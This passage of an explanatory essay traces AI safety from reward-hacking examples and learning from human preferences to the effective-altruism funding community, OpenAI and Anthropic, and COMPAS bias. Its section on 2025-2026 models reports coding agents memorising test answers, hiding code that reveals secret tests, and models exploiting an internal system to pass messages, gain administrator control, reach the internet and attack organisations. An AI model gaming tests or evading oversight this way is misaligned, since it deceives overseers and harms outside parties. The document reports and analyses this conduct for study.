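| Cover the camera | 1 | 100 − 1 = 99 | Dirty |

A program that maximises its points will cover the camera even if it has no intention to deceive. If the robot happens to block its camera once during training, reinforcement learning will make it do so more often.

A longer shift does not help. If the shift lasts *T* steps and cleaning takes *k* steps, the advantage of cheating is

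(*T* − 1) − (*T* − *k*) = *k* − 1

which is 19 points here however long the robot works. The advantage depends only on how hard the honest work is. In an office that takes 60 steps to clean, honest work earns 40 points and cheating still earns 99.

One obvious repair, capping the reward at 80 points, also fails because both strategies then earn 80 and the robot has no reason to prefer cleaning. Inspections work better. Suppose the owner checks with probability *p* and deducts 100 points for a covered camera. Cheating is then worth 99 − 100*p* on average, which is less than 80 only if *p* is above 0.19, so the owner has to check about one shift in five. For the 60-step office, *p* has to be above 0.59. Harder jobs need more supervision, and the problem of scalable oversight arises because supervision is expensive.

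Amodei and colleagues argue that bad rewards have general causes that researchers can study, and are not just the result of incompetent design. One cause is that the robot sees the office only through its camera, so any reward based on the camera can go up when the view gets worse. Another is Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a good measure stops being one when people make it a target. A robot that uses more bleach usually cleans more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. A sensor or chip also has to compute the reward, and a capable enough system could tamper with it. If a person gives the reward, the system could gain by coercing that person.

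"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites an evolutionary program that was meant to design a circuit that keeps time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. In 2016 there was little evidence that such faults mattered in practice. Amodei and colleagues conceded that simple systems might not have them, or that engineers could correct them without much harm, but expected them to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

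### Setting superintelligence aside

Amodei and colleagues mention Bostrom's book in their introduction but don't argue about it. They write that public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. They add that invoking such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation, as some of Bostrom's critics had complained. They credit the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI with earlier work on several of the same problems at "a more philosophical level".

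"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" changed the method more than the worry. A machine that tampers with its reward or coerces its supervisor is close to the one Bostrom described, and Amodei told Conn in the interview that he thought an extremely powerful system with these problems would produce some of Bostrom's scenarios. He called his disagreement with the people who worked on such scenarios "tactical". He wanted problems that he could test, revise and test again, and he hoped that the results would later apply to stronger systems. The paper does not settle whether they do, and an experiment with vases in a simulated room might reveal little about a system that can recognise an experiment.

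According to Amodei, almost everyone liked the paper. Newspapers wrote that Google was getting practical about AI, and even Etzioni said that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought Etzioni and others had disliked the vagueness of the older warnings, which gave researchers nothing to write a paper about.

The authors had worked to win this reception. Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the authors collected problems that people already agreed were reasonable and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. Olah also talked to about 20 colleagues at Google Brain to build support for publication. He later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, and in a conversation among the founders he described the paper as "almost a kind of political project". Looking back, he thought the paper had not chosen the right problems but had been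 important for building consensus.

David Krueger, who has long researched existential risk from AI, gives a similar account of the field's name. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that people adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015, in what he views as an effort to make the worry about existential risk legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as his example and thinks the effort partly worked. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, his fellow director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. People who cared mainly about extinction had popularised the longer term because "AI safety" had become too broad for them.

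Olah's memory supports the part about legitimacy, but it does not show that the breadth was a disguise. Within weeks of publication, when he had no need to reconstruct his motives, Amodei said he was troubled in their own right by brittle speech recognisers and a Google photo program that had labelled black people as gorillas. The authors probably wanted both to gain legitimacy and to address failures like these. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that public discussions often refer to accident risk as "AI safety", so the label was already in use. The ambiguity that Harding and Kirk-Giannini found in the term a decade later was useful to the people who first spread it.

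### The racing boat and learning from human preferences

Six months after the paper, Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark published a better example than the radio. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race.

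The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It steered the boat in a circle, timed to hit each target just as it came back, and never finished the course. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track, but the program still scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained more generally that designers often add small rewards on the way to a goal to speed up learning, and that these can change which strategy is best. The targets were meant to draw the boat along the course, but hitting three that kept returning earned more than hitting every target on the course once.

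The example showed that the fault could arise without a careless designer or an intelligent machine, though it was a single case in a harmless game, and anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see what was wrong. One remedy Amodei and Clark suggested was to let people judge the program's behaviour. They guessed that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Their method suits tasks that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a backflip. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score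 each moment of behaviour in a way that fits these choices. The program then trains on the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

The predictor connects numbers with choices through a formula that resembles the rating system for chess players. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) / [ exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂) ]

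With *R*₁ = 3 and *R*₂ = 1, the formula gives about an 88% chance that the person prefers clip 1. If the person prefers clip 2, training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

The method needed few comparisons, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's experience. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one researcher made in less than an hour. On eight standard tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons gave results almost as good as training on the true reward. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, the same ones DeepMind had used in 2013, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The program beat ordinary training on one game but never got past the first level of another.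 Five hours of feedback would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

This was progress on scalable oversight, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT. The method did not eliminate reward hacking, because the predicted reward is only a stand-in for what people want. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a program that played the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. The human judges could also be wrong. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which looked the same to the person watching.

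### Reward hacking in the models of 2025 and 2026

Many programmers now use language models as coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, often rewarding them for passing automated tests. Passing is supposed to mean that the software works, much as an empty camera image was supposed to mean that the office was clean.

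*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and some visible tests, and held back other tests that combined the same features as a real user would. The leading agents all got near-perfect scores on the visible tests and lower scores on the hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run), produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers. Ordinary bugs that appear when features interact can also cause a gap between the two scores, but the compiler is hard to explain as anything other than cheating.

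Cheating on this scale makes the models difficult to measure. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model's draft submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. METR normally reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400, if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures a sound measurement.

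The cleaning-robot calculation suggests that cheating should help most where honest work is hardest, and two studies fit this. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models difficult programming problems after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database where that history is stored, then the whole disk. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found that some that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In 72% of the cases of cheating, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often treating the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

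Gui regards the behaviour as a habit that models acquire in training environments where answers leak, not as a sign of intelligence. Thaman has some evidence for a link with training from one pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, and a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning cheated much more. The results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. In *SpecBench* the smaller models had the larger gaps, while Rogero cites other tests in which stronger models generally cheated more, with exceptions for some companies' models.

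Asking a model not to reward hack does not solve the problem. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which models reward hacked 80% of the time with the original instructions, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. The differences between these figures may mean little without the number of attempts, but neither request came close to working. A technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, is more promising. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, and that giving this permission reduced the effect. Nobody fully understands why, and later work has found gaps in the technique.

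In July 2026 the cheating did harm outside the laboratory. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It removed the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way in, reached the internet and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test material. They were apparently looking for answers to the tests they had been set. MIRI has warned about such behaviour for two decades and has a stake in how the incident is presented, but Rogero takes the main facts from OpenAI's statements and a talk on the incident by two presenters. Concrete Problems in AI Safety defined accidents in a way that covers this incident, which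 began with a reward for passing tests.

METR was partly reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour a month earlier, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, it would probably also detect something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. Bostrom had raised the same doubt about good test records, and METR was now applying it to a commercial product.

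### The people around the machine

None of the five problems describes a company that discovers a breach, patches it and carries on. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York, had criticised the framework for similar omissions years before. They posted their short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), online in January 2024 but apparently wrote it around 2020, since it cites nothing later. They took three of the five problems, found real failures that seemed to match, and asked what had gone wrong.

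For safe exploration, they chose the example of cars that learn on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which an engineer would call a failure of perception. Test cars are expected to fail sometimes, so the car had a human operator, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

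In May 2016, a Tesla crashed near Williston, Florida, after its Autopilot system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, so the car had the off switch that safety researchers ask for. The switch was of little use because he relied on the system too much to be ready and did not know he needed to take over. Investigators found that the car's method of checking his attention, through the steering wheel, was ineffective.

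Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, a program meant to advise on cancer treatment. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that it could not adapt when regulators approved an important new drug in 2018 on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They present the end of the Houston project as a consequence, but the article they cite for it dates from 2017, before the approval, so the drug cannot explain the closure, though it can still illustrate Watson's weakness. The case also fits scalable oversight imperfectly, since a program that fails when medicine changes looks more like an example of distributional shift.

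Raji and Dobbe's general point holds despite these problems. Amodei and colleagues ask whether a system did what its designer intended, but the designer's intention may be part of the trouble. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company got what it wanted but harmed customers, who sued over their privacy. Building a system can also do harm before anyone uses it, as when poorly paid workers label disturbing images. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to start from real failures, to study how engineers build and maintain systems, and to give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

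Amodei and colleagues had already described side effects as harms to others, warned that technical methods would not replace testing, and listed fairness, privacy and abuse as related problems for other people to work on. The three cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often organisations, rather than algorithms, are to blame. But they do show that a company could solve a problem on the paper's list, by providing an operator or an off switch, and still have an accident.

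### What researchers study under the name

The list of 2016 was a proposal, and a later review shows what researchers actually worked on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, one of which was *Concrete Problems*. After reading, they kept 383, about one in seven, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

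1. noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data
2. lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect
3. system misspecification, such as wrong requirements or unsuitable design choices
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that differ from what people want
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the input to fool a model
7. non-stationary distributions, where conditions change after training
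8. undesirable behaviour, including machines that resist correction or tamper with their reward

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk belong to the last and smallest group. Most of the research tested practical methods on existing kinds of systems, and about 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute the growth in yearly publications since 2016 partly to the spread of neural networks. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on making aircraft and medicines safe, and that presenting it as a campaign against extinction drives away people who do relevant work.

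This is a convincing description of the journals, but the search method favoured the result. The search looked for papers on machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is the ordinary statistical term for a method that tolerates noisy data, so noise unsurprisingly came first. People who work on existential risk often publish on company websites, as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review left out most of these sources. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, before most of the research on coding agents that cheat on their tests.

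## Effective altruism, donors and the founding of companies in the name of safety

Many people who work on existential risk can do without journals because they belong to a community with its own forums, funders and careers service. Effective altruists built much of this community. Their movement began with two small Oxford charities, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023). Giving What We Can, started in 2009, helped people find the most effective charities and commit part of their income to them. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, began giving career advice in 2011. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* recounts that in February 2012 a group including the philosophers Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took in both charities.

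Early effective altruists mostly supported remedies for poverty and disease, such as malaria nets and deworming pills. They chose causes by asking how much good an extra dollar would do, which led some of them to focus on preventing human extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, and far more if future generations count. GiveWell gave similar reasons for looking into AI, saying that the stakes were high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. The weak point of the calculation is the one-in-a-million figure. Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without nets, but nobody can measure whether a grant to an AI researcher lowered the risk of extinction by that much, or at all.

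### How the community produces knowledge

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how this community's ideas spread. Ahmed had met its members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and thought them close-knit but outside the mainstream. Then Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began to give the community large sums through a foundation called the Future Fund. Ahmed expected the money to increase the community's influence, as she explains in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). The study, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in Burrell and Metcalf's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the journal First Monday.

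Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety, in the narrow sense, as the work of an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They started with the Future Fund and looked at who was doing AI safety work, then examined four practices that sustain the group. A summary by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) lists these as forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the study an ethnography, a close description of a group's customs. Such a study can show how the customs reinforce one another, but not how many members hold a belief or whether it is true.

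The forums and career advice draw readers into the movement. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed describes graduates in subjects such as computer science, mathematics and philosophy who find the blogs and then read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. 80,000 Hours advises them on where to work, and its top two recommendations in 2022 were technical research on AI safety and the governance of AI, as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru noted in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*. Recruits post their research on forums, where others build on it quickly and without peer review. Some people joined without sharing all of the movement's ideas. Ahmed met people who wore its merchandise because they enjoyed its members' company, and professors who had used Future Fund money to take a semester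 off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

Members of the community use forecasts to judge how urgent their work is. They estimate when machines will match people and how likely a catastrophe would then be, and donors use these estimates to set budgets. Ahmed objects that the community has also created polling organisations whose statistics reach the press and politicians. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, is part of this community, but most of the people it surveys are not. Its 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The wording of a question and the choice of who replies can both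 raise such a figure, so it should not be read as a measurement of the risk, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only insiders worry.

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Nine of the ten did discuss remaining risks or limitations in some depth.

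Ahmed and colleagues are not neutral observers. Burrell, who edited the special issue, places herself in the AI ethics community, which competes with AI safety for attention. She also says the contributors reviewed one another's papers, which leaves them open to the same charge of insularity that they make against the forums. But the practices they describe are easy to find in the AI safety community's own documents, and the Future Fund's prize is the clearest example.

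### A prize for changing a donor's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone who published an analysis that changed its forecasts about AGI by a set amount. Beckstead, who now ran the fund, supplied the probabilities in those forecasts. The fund defined AGI roughly as a computer program that can do any human job at a cost of $25 an hour or less.

| Proposition | Stated probability | Thresholds for the prize | Change in the odds needed |
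|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Divide by 2.3 or multiply by 3.3 |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Divide by 3.5 |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Divide by 2.3 or multiply by 3.1 |

The last column follows from the standard rule for revising a probability. If *p* is the probability of a proposition, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

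new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the proposition is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A probability of 15% means odds of 15/85, or about 0.18, and 35% means 35/65, or about 0.54. To win, an essay therefore had to offer evidence about three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. That is weaker evidence than a positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, which multiplies the odds by 18.

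Beckstead described his figures as fair betting odds and said they did not come from detailed models confirmed by strong regularities in the data. Some readers complained that they could not refute his reasons without knowing them. Others pointed out that entrants could not win by arguing that a different cause deserved the money. The fund was also judging challenges to its own beliefs, and Beckstead admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would acknowledge a mistake. As a check, he promised that a panel of "superforecasters", people with good records on short-term predictions, would review some entries.

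FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the fund could show whether it was open to changing its views. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely. He referred entrants to a similar contest run by the Open Philanthropy Project, which received 135 submissions and, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, divided $225,000 among six winners. That total was less than half of what the Future Fund had offered for a single successful entry.

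### Money and people

Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had been the field's main donor for years before FTX appeared. It grew out of GiveWell, which had paused its own study of AI when it heard about the San Juan conference. When GiveWell published its overview in August 2015, its scientific advisers included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Musk's $10 million was the largest gift of 2015, but in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI alone, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

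By then donors and researchers knew each other well. Open Philanthropy disclosed with the grant that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Ahmed says the community has no culture of disclosure and that she has seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's notice is a counterexample to her first claim, though it did not remove the conflict of interest.

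Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI in a little under two years from January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. This is about $100 million a year, roughly fifty times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, but this sum includes causes such as global health. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

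Staff numbers are harder to establish. The database AI Watch lists 245 positions in AI safety that began in 2014, 630 in 2016 and 809 in 2018. The same person can be counted more than once (Christiano appears at nine organisations), and another 1,237 positions have no start date. The yearly totals then level off and fall sharply after 2021, but this probably reflects gaps in the records, since other evidence suggests growth. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field on LessWrong, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

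### OpenAI and Anthropic

Some readers of the same arguments decided to build the technology themselves. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May, when Google already owned DeepMind, he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

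Altman, Musk and several researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion. Their launch statement set the goal of advancing digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to earn a financial return. They wrote that they could not predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory that put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The cost of computing soon strained this plan, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm to attract investors.

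Dario Amodei, who had led the research behind OpenAI's large language models, left with his sister Daniela, Chris Olah and other colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. They said the company would build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". Amodei later told Fortune that his group had believed that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that "you needed something in addition to just scaling the models up", namely alignment. Together, these beliefs gave the group a reason to build large models itself rather than leave the work to others.

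Anthropic's early money came from the same circle that funded the institutes. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the San Juan conference, led the first investment round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a trillion-dollar company.

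### The objection that the warnings started the race

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, argues in the interview with Hendrix that "the very people who are screaming about AGI doom" largely caused the danger. In Torres's account, this community gave the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the idea that superintelligence would be the most important event in history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's most insistent pessimist, helped DeepMind find funding. Gebru likewise accuses effective altruism of "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

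There is good evidence of the link for OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces Altman's decision to the writings of the "doomers", and Altman himself wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Torres goes further, claiming that without these ideas people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now, which is much harder to establish. Neural networks were improving for other reasons, Google could see their commercial value, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The warnings probably changed who entered the race and when, but nobody knows whether there would have been a race without them.

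The founders reply that somebody was going to build the technology anyway. Altman had already made this argument in his email, and Anthropic repeats it in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. The company calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the front "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

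How good a bet this is depends on how much the newcomer speeds up everyone else. Suppose a careless developer would run a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one 10%. The careful company has a probability *q* of getting there first, but by competing it makes all developers hurry and adds *r* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then

*q*(0.10 + *r*) + (1 − *q*)(0.20 + *r*) = 0.20 − 0.10*q* + *r*

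Joining the race lowers the overall risk only if the risk the company adds, *r*, is smaller than 0.10*q*, where *q* is its chance of winning. A company with one chance in three of winning would have to add less than 3.3 percentage points of risk. These inputs are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula also leaves out that a careful company could persuade its rivals to copy its safety methods, which would help its case, and that a faster race leaves everyone less time to invent such methods.

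A more cynical version of the objection is that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or obtain regulations that shut out competitors. Alexander replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. His first point is persuasive about motives, and Altman's blog post of February 2015 supports it. But it does not answer Torres's argument, which is most convincing if the founders were sincere, because people who expect a machine to decide humanity's fate have a strong reason to want to build it first.

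### What researchers gained and lost outside universities

Researchers had practical reasons to leave universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, and most academics could not study such a model from the inside. Government agencies funded little alignment research, and many academics thought the subject disreputable. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

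Speed also mattered. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect AGI within two years are unlikely to wait for peer review. Forums gave quick and detailed replies, and non-profits offered freedom from commercial pressure. Knowing candidates personally saved time on hiring. The independent researcher Alex Altair said he can message someone he knows without the vetting a stranger would need.

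The same habits made errors harder to catch. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with the established literature. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the popularity of this research to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of language in apes fifty years ago. The ape researchers badly wanted to see language and over-interpreted what the animals did. The paper uses the comparison to warn about research methods, and it treats the risk of scheming as serious.

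Researchers inside companies face a different constraint. A former employee described OpenAI's review of publications as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who mostly commented on how a paper would look. Another former researcher said that staff needed much less evidence to claim that AI would be good than to discuss its downsides. These complaints come from a few people who have left, but they suggest that a researcher who moves from a university to a company may avoid slow reviewers but face reviewers with a stake in what the paper says.

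Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disputes the charge of insularity. He points to members in many countries and professions, including law professors and people who build AI, and to officials in Europe and Japan who share some of their concerns. He defines the community loosely enough to include people who have only raised similar doubts, so he and Ahmed are partly describing different groups. A concern can spread widely while a few donors in two or three cities still decide which research to fund. Transformer is an example of these donors' reach, as it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

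### The charge that the movement is too close to the companies

On the day of Anthropic's stock-market listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. According to Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, the listing made billionaires and multimillionaires of many Anthropic employees who are effective altruists or sympathise with them. If they give as the movement recommends, some of their money will go to groups that test AI companies or lobby for laws to restrain them. Those groups would then depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

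People also move between funders, AI companies and the organisations that test AI models. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on whether AI would seek power influenced Beckstead's estimate of 15%, led the team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind its grants. He left at the end of October 2025 for a job at Anthropic, helping to design the character of its model. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out his reasons and his views on safety-minded people at AI companies. He showed the essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. A founder and several researchers at METR, whose tests both developers and journalists rely on, came from leading AI companies, and METR has also hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

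Such ties create a motive for leniency, but they do not prove that anyone has been lenient. METR, for example, published its findings on cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of catastrophe, credits Anthropic with taking stands that hurt its own interests and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He adds in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company's very good models are "not entirely a good thing". Nolan describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company controls the movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration attacks effective altruists for spreading "doom".

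Public criticism harms a company less than a halt to its work, so it is a weak test of Williams's claim that the movement cannot stop the industry. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but this does not test the claim, because the company's managers chose the delay and can end it.

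## Bias in deployed systems and the separate growth of AI ethics from 2016

While the donors and founders who feared superintelligence prepared for machines that nobody had built, journalists, lawyers, social scientists and some computer scientists examined software that courts, police and employers already used. They counted the programs' mistakes and checked who suffered from them. Their work became the core of AI ethics, and its best-known finding appeared on 23 May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

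### A score for future crime

The company Northpointe sold American courts a program called COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter jail answer a questionnaire, and the program turns their answers into scores labelled "low" risk (1 to 4), "medium" (5 to 7) or "high" (8 to 10). The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a story for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that courts across the country used such software and that it was "biased against blacks".

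A researcher who had reviewed 19 similar tools told the reporters that she could find no substantial set of American studies on such bias. Florida has strong open-records laws, so the reporters asked the county for its scores and received those of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They then searched public records for later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

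| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders with a low score) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
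| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

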